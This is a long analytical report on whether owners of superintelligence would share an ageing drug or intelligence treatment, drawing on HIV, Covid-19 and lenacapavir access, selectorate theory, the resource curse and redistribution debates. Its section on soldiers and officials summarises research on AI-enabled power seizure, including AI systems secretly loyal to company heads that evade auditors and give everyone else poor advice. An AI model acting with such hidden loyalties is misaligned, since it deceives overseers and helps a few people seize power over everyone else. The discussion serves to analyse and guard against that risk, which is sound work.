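In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year. Cipla could do this because the drugs were fairly easy to copy and India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, only on ways of making them.

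The original manufacturers made very little money in Africa, but they had a reason to resist cheap sales there. Suppose a year's supply costs $30 to make, a thousand rich patients would pay $20,000 each, and 100,000 poor patients would pay $40 each.

| Pricing | Patients treated | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 for everyone | 1,000 | $19.97 million |
| $40 for everyone | 101,000 | $1.01 million |
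| $20,000 for the rich, $40 for the poor | 101,000 | $20.97 million |

If the company charges a single price, it makes the most profit by leaving out 99% of patients. So *SENSible Question* is wrong to assume that a profit-seeking owner always wants more customers. Charging two prices is slightly more profitable, but only if rich patients can't get the cheap version. If about 5% of them did, the company would lose all it had gained by selling to the poor. A generic manufacturer such as Cipla doesn't face this risk because it has no expensive sales to protect.

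Activists also put pressure on drug companies that resisted cheaper medicines. In 1998 drug companies went to court to stop a South African law that allowed cheaper imports. Protests spread around the world, and in April 2001 the 39 companies still involved dropped the case. That November, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed that countries could override patents to protect public health.

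Mistaken beliefs, as well as high prices, were obstacles to HIV treatment in Africa. In 2001 the head of the American aid agency argued against large-scale treatment there partly because, he said, many Africans could not take pills at set times. Later studies found that African patients took their pills at least as reliably as North Americans. South Africa's government delayed treatment even when it could get drugs cheaply, because its president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS. Researchers at Harvard estimated in 2008 that this delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, which is probably the best estimate of the deaths from any single delay in HIV treatment.

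Low prices helped most once donors paid for treatment. The Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started in 2002. In 2003 President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, an American programme with a planned budget of $15 billion over five years. The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives. By 2016, more than half of all people with HIV were on treatment, 20 years after treatment became common in rich countries.

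That progress depended on donors who could withdraw their support. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and clinics in several countries closed or cut their services. It soon exempted HIV treatment but not most prevention. UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, projected that a permanent loss of American support would cause about 4 million extra deaths by 2029. The United States kept paying for much of the treatment, and deaths had not surged by the end of 2025. *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* (Ungar, 2026) reports a WHO estimate of 570,000 HIV-related deaths for that year, which is below the UNAIDS estimate of 630,000 for 2024. Deaths from missed tests and prevention would take longer to appear.

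### Covid-19 vaccines

Britain began vaccinating its public against Covid-19 in December 2020. Clarke and colleagues note that American politicians were among the first in their country to get the vaccine, but every American adult could book a dose by April 2021. The gap between countries lasted much longer. According to Our World in Data, a research group that collected official figures, about half of people in high-income countries had received a dose by mid-2021, compared with about 1% in low-income countries. By the end of that year the shares were roughly 75% and 9%. Low-income countries reached about 25% near the end of 2022.

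Rich governments had signed contracts early and bought far more than they needed. Canada had secured up to about ten doses per resident. COVAX, a scheme to supply poorer countries, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little under half of that. It had relied on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. But India, much like the rich countries that bought vaccines, put its own people first, and stopped most exports in March 2021 when its epidemic grew much worse.

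Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid-19 deaths in their first year of use, based on recorded deaths, and close to 20 million if unrecorded deaths are included. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. The 600,000 figure comes from a model and depends on uncertain death counts in poor countries, but it is the best available estimate of deaths caused by the delay in vaccination.

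In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid-19 products. Supporters argued that this would let factories in poorer countries make their own vaccines. Drug companies replied that the real obstacles were scarce materials and skills not described in patents, rather than the patents themselves. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the WTO did not agree on one until June 2022. That waiver was much narrower than the original proposal, and by then vaccines were no longer scarce.

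Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no rival was selling a copy of its vaccine a year later. In early 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a small laboratory batch without Moderna's help, so copying was possible but slow. Moderna could have shortened the delay by teaching other manufacturers, but a waiver would not have forced it to do so.

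Contagion did less to encourage sharing with COVID-19 than it had with smallpox, because vaccinated people had good protection against severe illness and their governments could improve it with another dose. Health officials often said that nobody was safe until everyone was, since new variants could arise anywhere. In August 2021 the WHO asked rich countries to delay third doses until poorer countries had more first ones, but most went ahead.

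### Lenacapavir

By 2026 companies and donors were sharing one new medicine much faster. Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, is a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV. It nearly eliminated new infections in two large trials. Ungar gives a US list price of $28,218 a year before insurance, about 700 times the generic price of $40 in 120 low- and middle-income countries.

Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences for lenacapavir in October 2024, before any country had approved the drug for HIV prevention. Donors then reduced the manufacturers' risk. The Gates Foundation offered one of them, Hetero, upfront money and guaranteed sales, according to the O'Neill Institute (2025). American regulators approved Gilead's version in June 2025, and Zambia launched it that December. The first generic supplies reached Zambia in November 2026, according to The Global Fund's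 *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). They arrived about two years after the final trials, while poorer countries usually wait six years or more for a similar generic, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation.

Lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV, arrived early in poorer countries but has reached few of the people who need it. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's market update *Lenacapavir and Long-Acting HIV PrEP* (2026) counted just over 11,000 people who had started the injections in eight poorer countries by about April. The United States and the Global Fund had promised enough for 3 million people over two to three years, while about 20 million a year need protection. Patients also take tablets when they begin the injections, and generic tablets will come later than the generic injection. Make Medicines Affordable's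 *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that this delay could undermine the whole programme.

The licences also leave out many middle-income countries, including Brazil. According to MSF, about a quarter of new HIV infections occur in places that can't buy the $40 version. The pricing example helps explain why. Gilead loses almost nothing by letting other companies supply countries that could never have paid its price. It has more to lose in countries that can pay something, so their poorer citizens may wait longer than people in much poorer places.

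### Do technologies always become cheap and spread?

The delays have become much shorter, although the milestones below differ too much for an exact comparison.

| Technology | Early use | Wider use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation | Royal family, 1720s | Whole English villages, 1760s | About 40 years |
| Smallpox vaccine | England, 1796 | End of smallpox worldwide, 1977 | About 180 years |
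| HIV treatment | Rich countries, 1996 | Half of all people with HIV, 2016 | About 20 years |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Britain, December 2020 | A quarter of people in low-income countries, late 2022 | About 2 years |
| Lenacapavir for prevention | United States, June 2025 | First generic supplies in Africa, November 2026 | About 17 months, with few users so far |

High prices, indifference and governments' preference for their own citizens explain most of these delays. None of the cases offers good evidence that rulers withheld a medicine because healthy people would threaten them. This is mildly reassuring about the ageing drug, which would also mainly keep people healthy. The cases are weaker evidence about the intelligence treatment, since none of these medicines made anyone cleverer than normal.

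Deaton (2011), in *What does the empirical evidence tell us*, counts health inequalities that come from medical innovation among the most benign. That is reasonable if the innovations later reach everybody, but their spread depended on other people being able to copy them, rival manufacturers wanting to sell them, and governments or donors paying for people who could not. Because smallpox was contagious, healthy people also had a reason to protect their neighbours. A single owner of superintelligence could remove or weaken most of these conditions.

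Copying would be hardest to prevent if the ageing drug were a simple pill, because anyone who obtained one could have a chemist analyse it. An owner who wanted to keep the drug exclusive would have to watch every dose. Copying would be easier to prevent if the treatment were as hard to make as Moderna's vaccine, or if the owner's AI had to design a different version for each patient. Users of a personal AI that runs on the owner's computers would receive nothing they could copy.

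Rival manufacturers also need a government that lets them operate. Cipla could sell its copies because Indian law allowed it and no drug company could overrule India. An owner of superintelligence who controlled only a company might also be unable to stop copies. One who also controlled the major governments could ban copies almost everywhere, and no other AI developer would be able to invent a substitute.

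Governments can buy medicines for the public only if they have their own money and want to spend it on health. If one owner received most of the world's income, governments could buy only what he allowed. Activists would also lose influence, because their campaigns over HIV drugs relied on courts, newspapers and companies that cared about their reputations. Aging isn't contagious, so preventing contagion would not be a reason to share treatments for it.

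Superintelligence would probably make medicines much cheaper to produce, just as AI itself has been getting cheaper. But when only one company may sell a drug, the price patients pay can be far above the production cost, as it is for lenacapavir. An owner who wanted money would still sell the ageing drug to everyone who could pay enough, but one who already had all the money he could use would have no commercial reason to sell it.

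## Whether elites would still need the population

An owner of superintelligence with all the money he could use might still share the ageing drug if he needed other people alive and working. Rulers have always needed workers to produce things, taxpayers to fund the state, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out orders. The pessimists' third premise is that AI could do all of this.

### What people have to bargain with

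European elites accepted public schools, welfare and wider voting rights in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because industry needed skilled and healthy workers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that riots and strikes threatened elites' safety as well as production. Even a feudal lord, who specialised in violence, depended on others to grow his food and on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to keep his estate running.

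Needing people doesn't always lead rulers to treat them well. American slaveholders needed the labor of enslaved people and still made it a crime to teach them to read. People can bargain with a ruler only if they can withhold their work and the ruler loses something when they do.

AI would weaken that threat. Suppose a strike stops all production at a factory and costs the owner 100 a day. He has good reason to settle quickly. If machines could keep 95% of production going, the strike would cost him 5 a day, and the workers would probably run out of savings before he gave in.

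Wages could fall for a similar reason. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1. If a robot could do everything a worker does for $1 an hour, employers would have no reason to pay the worker more than that, and a full year's work would earn about $2,000. People might still have jobs, but nobody in a rich country could live on the pay unless food and housing became much cheaper.

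The power to strike could even pass from workers to AI companies. In Carvalho's scenario, a few of these companies control much of the world's mental labour, so they could paralyse a country by refusing to serve it.

### Ten supporters or a million

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explain whom a ruler has to please. In their selectorate theory, the *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler can't do without. He stays in power as long as its members expect to do better under him than under a challenger.

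A ruler can reward his supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, which go only to them. He can also provide public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everybody. Suppose he has a budget of 100, and that spending all of it on public goods would be worth 1 to each person in the country.

| Key supporters | Each one's share of the budget | Each one's benefit from public goods | What the ruler does |
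|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | Pays his supporters |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | Provides public goods |

A ruler who depends on a million people may be just as selfish as one who depends on ten, but he provides clean water because he can't afford to bribe that many people.

Supporters are also cheaper to keep when they are easy to replace. If only ten people in the country can command an army or run a ministry, a challenger will need the same ten, so a supporter who deserts can expect a good job afterwards. If the ruler can pick any ten people out of 10,000, a deserter has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the next coalition, so he will stay for less and the ruler can keep the difference. An AI system that could do any general's job would make every general this easy to replace.

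The ageing drug could be a public good, if a government supplies it to everyone, or a private one, if a ruler gives it only to his ten key supporters. AI might reduce the number of supporters he needs, which would make the second option more likely. AI would also enlarge his budget. If the budget grew to 100,000, ten supporters could each receive 10,000, and spending 100 on public goods would cost each of them only 10. He would still have no reason to spend the 100 unless another 10 meant very little to people that rich (see *Whether a small share from the very rich would be enough*).

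Selectorate theory is difficult to test because democracies differ from autocracies in many ways besides having larger winning coalitions. Paglayan's finding that autocrats built schools long before their countries became democratic fits the theory poorly. If these rulers wanted workers, soldiers or obedient subjects, they had a reason to educate people outside the winning coalition, and AI might remove that reason.

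### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that rulers and firms that live on income from AI will lose their reason to invest in people. They begin with a hypothetical AI system that does a junior office worker's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the worker costs. Most firms would replace their juniors gradually, first hiring fewer, then none, and then laying off the ones they had. As the AI improved, it would replace managers too, until a few executives directed a workforce of AI systems.

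Governments would then collect less from wages and more from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of average government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share grew until a few AI companies provided most government revenue, the government would raise no extra revenue by teaching children to read or getting sick people back to work. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine think nobody with money would have a reason to pay for them.

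Drago and Laine argue that companies could still find customers even if most people lost their wages and couldn't buy much, because owners have wants of their own. A rocket company could sell to someone who wants to settle Mars, and buy its energy and robots from other companies, without selling anything to ordinary households.

The argument also assumes that AI earns a large rent, which requires it to stay scarce. If dozens of firms sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it, and users would get most of the gain. Carvalho thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Such competition would leave AI companies with much less power, but he thinks it would not restore the need for workers, since employers can replace people even more easily with cheap AI than with expensive AI. People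 without jobs could at least run a good AI themselves, which would help most if they also owned something for it to work with, such as land or a machine.

Drago and Laine want to spread AI that makes people more useful before AI that replaces them, and eventually to give everyone an AI that serves its user directly. They see personal AI as a way to keep giving powerful people a reason to care about everyone else.

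### Do oil governments neglect their people?

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the *resource curse*, the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to have worse governments or poorer citizens than they otherwise would. A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers without taxing anyone, so it depends less on its people's work.

Drago and Laine's own example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is weak. The country has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and in 2024 nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals don't earn a government any money, and the country has also suffered long wars. Oil producers are a better comparison because their governments receive income from the oil.

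Researchers studying oil have mostly examined whether it helps autocrats stay in power. Ross (2015) reviews the evidence in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that it does. Among the countries that were autocracies in 1960 or at independence, none with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully become a democracy by 2008. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, though the link varied by region and by countries' institutions.

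Ross argues that the link between oil and autocracy is unlikely to exist merely because dictators pump more oil. Mining companies avoid unstable and undemocratic countries, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do. If oil did not help dictators, autocracies should therefore have less oil income than democracies.

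The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past, using records from 1800 to 2006, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography. They found no resource curse. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited or come to no political harm.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil made no clear difference until the 1970s. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 countries. Most of these became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil did so much faster over the same period, so oil may still have held the 53 back.

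They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and the profits went to rulers. This suggests that a government's politics would change most once it drew a large income from AI, either by taxing the companies or by owning them. If AI companies kept the profits and paid little tax, the government would still need ordinary taxpayers, although the companies' owners would not.

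Other researchers doubt even the recent effect. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil helped determine which countries exist. Some small Gulf monarchies became independent because they had oil, while similar places without oil became parts of larger countries and so never entered the data. After correcting for this, they no longer find that oil makes autocracies last longer. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014. They found signs of a curse when they did not account for the institutions each country already had, so those institutions probably explain some of the apparent curse.

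Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, though there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Its effect on democracies is much less clear. Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable too, and others find no effect. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019, and *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that it had not transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts. Oil may simply help whoever is already in charge. If AI income works the same way, its effect would depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the income arrives.

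### Why Oman's rulers shared and Equatorial Guinea's did not

A long-lasting autocracy can treat its people well, so studies of regime survival don't show whether oil leads rulers to neglect their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in 1970 and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources under a long-serving autocrat. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

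Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used schools and clinics to win over its supporters. Eibl and Hertog also compared oil-rich countries where such a movement appeared with similar ones where it did not. Over the next 15 years, the share of children in secondary school was about 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries. The results for primary schools were mixed. Threats had no such effect in countries without oil, whose rulers could less easily afford both soldiers and schools. They also had no such effect where the rebels wanted to break away rather than take over the government.

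So rulers who earned their money without their people's help sometimes shared a lot of it, but mainly when those people could remove them. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of removal would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI. Such a government could use surveillance to find rebels early, defeat them with cheap drones, and withdraw any benefits it had granted once the danger had passed. The result for Oman is therefore encouraging only while rebels have some chance of winning.

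Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It puts its oil income into a public investment fund. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is nearly 4 million kroner for each Norwegian. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) values the fund at more than $2 trillion and calls it the largest of its kind.

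Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969, and its voters could punish a government that stole the money. Its experience is good evidence that institutions can keep a valuable resource under public control. It is weaker evidence about a government that doesn't need its people, because only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil. The rest depends on Norwegians being healthy and educated enough to work.

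### Soldiers and officials who can't refuse

Rulers also need people to enforce their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on such cooperation, but that sufficiently advanced AI could replace it.

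The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems in an army, a government or a company openly obey one leader. A president might demand this to get his programme carried out, without planning a coup. Human staff can stall, leak documents or resign, but AI staff would do these things only if they were designed to, and few leaders would ask for that.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the institution they appear to serve. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, who could shape the systems before any army or ministry buys them. Outside auditors might miss these loyalties, especially if their own AI was much weaker than the company's.

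Exclusive access means a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. They could get better advice on political strategy, law and persuasion than all their opponents combined. Companies already use their best models internally before releasing them (see *Why AI developers release or hold back their strongest models*).

Each of these makes the others more likely. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide secret loyalties, and secretly loyal systems could give everyone else poor advice. A leader would not have to automate a whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when they could stop other units from intervening.

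The people closest to the leader would have good reason to oppose this. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler who came to power with human help could later replace his helpers with AI too. A general who understood this would refuse to buy soldiers that obey only the president. But each general might also worry that the others will agree to buy them, and that he will lose his job for refusing.

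Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent groups to have access to powerful AI. How widely they would share it depends on what it can do.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing and using weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Finding weaknesses in computer systems | First the people who defend important systems, then others |
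| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible, and otherwise board members, auditors and politicians from all parties |

A leader set on taking power would try to stop this sharing. Davidson and colleagues accept that, but they expect many people to seize power only if an easy opportunity comes up, and sharing would remove some of those opportunities. Taking AI away from an opposition party that already used it would also be harder than denying the party access in the first place.

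The last row of the table covers much of what personal AI would do for its users. Davidson and colleagues most want the public to have this ability, and a nervous ruler would most want to keep it to themselves for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues don't discuss the ageing drug, which would do little to prevent a coup.

### Sharing when other people are less useful

Under the sharing rule in *Enhancements that help everyone and enhancements that only help you win*, an owner gains by sharing an enhancement with k people when k·s > p, where s is the benefit he gets from sharing with each person and p is the value to him of being the only one with the enhancement. AI could lower s by doing the work other people do. It could also lower p, because an owner with a loyal AI army has less to fear from more capable subjects. The table keeps k at 1,000.

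| Situation | s | p | Owner's gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI replaces anyone | 2 | 1,500 | +500 |
| AI does half of what made people useful to him | 1 | 1,500 | −500 |
| AI also makes him more secure | 1 | 500 | +500 |
| AI does everything and he fears nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing no longer benefits the owner in the second row but does again in the third, so the order of events matters. If AI replaced office workers years before it replaced soldiers and police, the owner would have little use for most people but would still have reason to fear them. If it replaced soldiers and police first, he might never have a reason to stop sharing. In the last row, he gains nothing from either sharing or withholding, so a little goodwill could determine which he does.

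Specialists might keep their access longer than everyone else. In the earlier example, each of the 200 specialists gave the owner a benefit of 6, and sharing with them alone reduced the value of his exclusiveness by 300. If AI halved the benefit from each specialist to 3, he would still gain 600 − 300 = 300 by including them. He would stop sharing with them once that benefit fell below 1.5 each. But AI could make some specialists dispensable before other workers, such as programmers before plumbers.

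The intelligence treatment could slow the fall in s, because enhanced people could still do work that ordinary people no longer could. An owner whose AI was only about as good as a human expert might therefore want to give his scientists the treatment. He would no longer have this reason once AI was far better than even an enhanced human.

### Families that make everything themselves

Carvalho imagines what the rich might do once they no longer need other people. Today a family that owns a car factory sells the cars and spends the money on food, clothes and staff. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots, and the robots could farm its land, build its houses and teach its children. The family would stop hiring people and buying from them. It would also pay much less tax, because governments mostly tax wages, profits and sales, and there would be none of these to tax.

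In this scenario, rich families might fund research for themselves alone. Carvalho names anti-ageing medicine and genetic engineering as fields that could become *club goods*, which a group's members share and deny to everyone else. He sees no guarantee that scientific knowledge will stay public. Families who had lived apart from other people for decades might also lose all sympathy for them, much as Blake fears would happen if only the rich lived to 160.

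Carvalho adds that people may become less useful even without further progress in AI. A student who reads that AI outperforms 85% of programmers has less reason to learn programming. If many students respond by learning less, the next generation will be worse at it, employers will turn to AI sooner, and the following generation will have even less reason to learn.

He presents all this as an unlikely extreme that deserves attention because it would be so bad. One weakness is that a family's withdrawal from the economy doesn't in itself make anyone else poorer. Other people could go on growing food, teaching and providing medical care for one another as they do now, but would miss out on the new technologies. They would be in serious danger if the families also wanted their land, energy and minerals, which seems quite possible, since robots need all three. But a government that still had the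 power to tax could tax land and energy instead of sales, since farms and power stations are hard to hide.

### Votes, shares and rivals

People who do no paid work already receive a great deal in democracies. Governments give retired people pensions and medical care, though retirees pay for only part of what they get. Their votes count as much as anyone else's, and politicians are afraid to cut either benefit. This is perhaps the best evidence against the idea that a state looks after only the people it can profit from. The evidence is limited because most pensioners paid taxes for decades, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves.

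Courts and property rights could protect people too. Someone who owned shares in AI companies would receive an income without working, and a public fund like Norway's could hold shares for people who had none. But courts rely on officials and police to obey the law even when a president doesn't want them to. If AI systems loyal to the president replaced those officials and police, citizens would keep their votes and shares only as long as he chose to respect them. This danger, which Davidson and colleagues describe, is more basic than the loss of jobs, because shares could replace lost wages only if the law still protected them.

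Competition between states is a limited safeguard because it protects people only while they are useful to the state. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it works because more productive people make a country harder to conquer. If AI did the producing and the fighting, healthier or smarter citizens would add nothing to a country's strength. Drago and Laine suggest that a state taxing its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that did not.

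Divisions within the elite may protect people better. Nobody can build advanced AI alone. In early 2025, according to Carvalho, one Taiwanese company made 92% of the world's advanced processors, using machines that only one Dutch company produced. An AI developer also needs electricity, investors and its own government's permission. As long as these groups have different interests, each may want allies, and a politician who is losing to a rival has good reason to offer the public something. In selectorate theory's terms, a divided elite keeps the winning coalition larger. But the public is a useful ally only if it can affect the result, through votes, protests or AI of its own.

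AI had also not yet replaced most workers. In December 2026, governments in rich countries still raised most of their money by taxing what people earned and spent. Drago and Laine's forecast implies that firms will stop hiring junior staff well before they dismiss senior ones, so a drop in junior hiring could be an early warning that AI is replacing workers. Because firms also cut junior hiring in ordinary downturns, it would be more worrying if junior hiring stayed low after business recovered, especially in the firms that used the most AI.

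People will have the most bargaining power before AI can do their jobs. While workers can still stop production by striking, they might win shares in AI companies, or laws that prevent any one person from controlling an automated army. A promise of support later would run into the commitment problem, since elites could break it once they no longer needed workers.

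## Whether a small share from the very rich would be enough

People who had lost their bargaining power would depend on whatever the owners of AI chose to give them. Scott Alexander argues that this would be less frightening than it sounds, because in a rich enough world even stingy owners would give enough.

Alexander's essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* responds to a fear common in Silicon Valley, that anyone who isn't rich when AI takes over all work will join a permanent underclass. He expects either human extinction or plenty for everyone, and thinks there are few possible futures in which oligarchs take over. Even in those, he jokes, the worst case is owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10%. Readers had strong opinions about the moon, so in January 2026 Alexander explained the calculations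 behind it in *Open Thread 415*.

### How small the share could be

If an economy grows 100-fold, 1% of its new output equals everything it produces today. Redistributing that 1% could therefore keep people without jobs or savings as well off as they are now. After million-fold growth, which Alexander associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. He points out that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. People with savings would need even less help, since $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if stocks grew 100-fold along with the economy.

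The comparison with today's giving is a little too favorable to the rich, because American charity also pays for churches, universities and museums. The government's 25% comes from taxes, which people have to pay, so it is weak evidence of what owners would do if nobody could tax them.

The amount needed also depends on how many people are included. If the growth happened in the United States and Americans wanted to give everyone on Earth the present American average, they would need about 24 times as much as they would for Americans alone, because about one person in 24 is American.

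| Growth | Share needed for Americans | Share needed for the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1% | 24% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.0001% | 0.0024% |

So 100-fold growth might not be enough for people in other countries, while million-fold growth would make almost any goodwill sufficient.

Alexander's argument also assumes that property rights will survive, because otherwise the $25,000 in shares would be worth nothing. It further assumes that goodwill will last for as long as people live on gifts. A single gift of capital would be safer for them than a yearly allowance, which the giver could stop.

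Even if all this holds, the growth might come too late for some people. Alexander accepts that the first workers to lose their jobs could have a very bad time before the economy has grown 100-fold, and that there could be many of them. Some things will also stay scarce. An owner could give people all the food, medicine and entertainment they want and still outbid them for land.

### Why the gap would keep widening

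In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider inequality in the same kind of world. They argue that in the past, the growth of large fortunes partly corrected itself. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers would end this, and nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

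Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares it is probably above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

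They expect it to rise further, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies closed to small investors. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a quarter of its income, so its fortune grows by 15% a year. After 50 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the second, but the second is still more than 1,000 times as rich as when it started.

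Trammell and Patel can therefore be right about inequality while Alexander is right about poverty. They do assume in their forecast that the rich "do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic", but Alexander's argument requires only a very small amount of philanthropy, which would hardly change the Gini coefficient.

However, the less generous would tend to hold a growing share of wealth. If one owner gave away 1% of his fortune each year and another gave nothing, the giver would be 43% as rich as the other after a century of 20% returns. People who relied on gifts would slowly come to depend on owners who had never given anything. Poor countries would be especially vulnerable, because they have been catching up by putting cheap labour to better use, and that would no longer work.

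Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, which they think would need international agreement. Owners can avoid one country's tax by making all their new investments in another. An owner who started with equal amounts in both countries would take about a decade to have twice as much in the lower-tax one at a 5% return, but less than a year at a 100% return.

A tax also needs a government that answers to people who no longer produce anything. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, if society could find a safe way to use it. A commenter on their essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that biological weapons threaten people more than a state run by machines. Such a state would also have a reason to treat a large, free population as a danger. That reply is convincing, so most people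 would depend on the owners' goodwill or on laws made before the public lost its power.

### Does secure power make people kinder?

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated what one person, or a few, would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them over about ten rounds to address each other's objections, and still disagreed when they published. Both would prefer that nobody built such a system.

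In his longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that fear has made rulers behave worse. A king who lost his throne might die under torture along with his family, and his advisers had good reason to flatter him. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe from rivals and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd expects such a person to reconsider his values over decades or centuries and become better, which he sums up as "secure power probably purifies". He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the risk of a very bad one at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain this power, but stresses that he is very unsure of these numbers.

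His opponent thinks history shows that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power. King Leopold II treated Belgians well, but in the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents forced people to collect rubber, and millions probably died. The same man ruled both countries, so his character can't explain the difference. A ruler who doesn't need people's labour may be no kinder, since the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and still treated them badly. An owner with resources to spare might also prefer creatures he had designed to existing humans.

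Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber and the Americans wanted land, while an owner of superintelligence could get whatever he wanted without taking it from anyone. This reply works better for the Congo than for America, because robots and power stations need land too. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an owner who could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people alone. But an owner who could still build only on Earth would have much the same reason to take land as the American settlers had. Herd himself expects the transition could be rough.

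He also blames many deaths under dictators on ignorance. The party chief of Ryazan promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed. A loyal superintelligence would prevent mistakes like this, but only if the ruler listened to it. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies that were causing a famine. Mao Zedong dismissed him and kept the policies, and tens of millions of people died.

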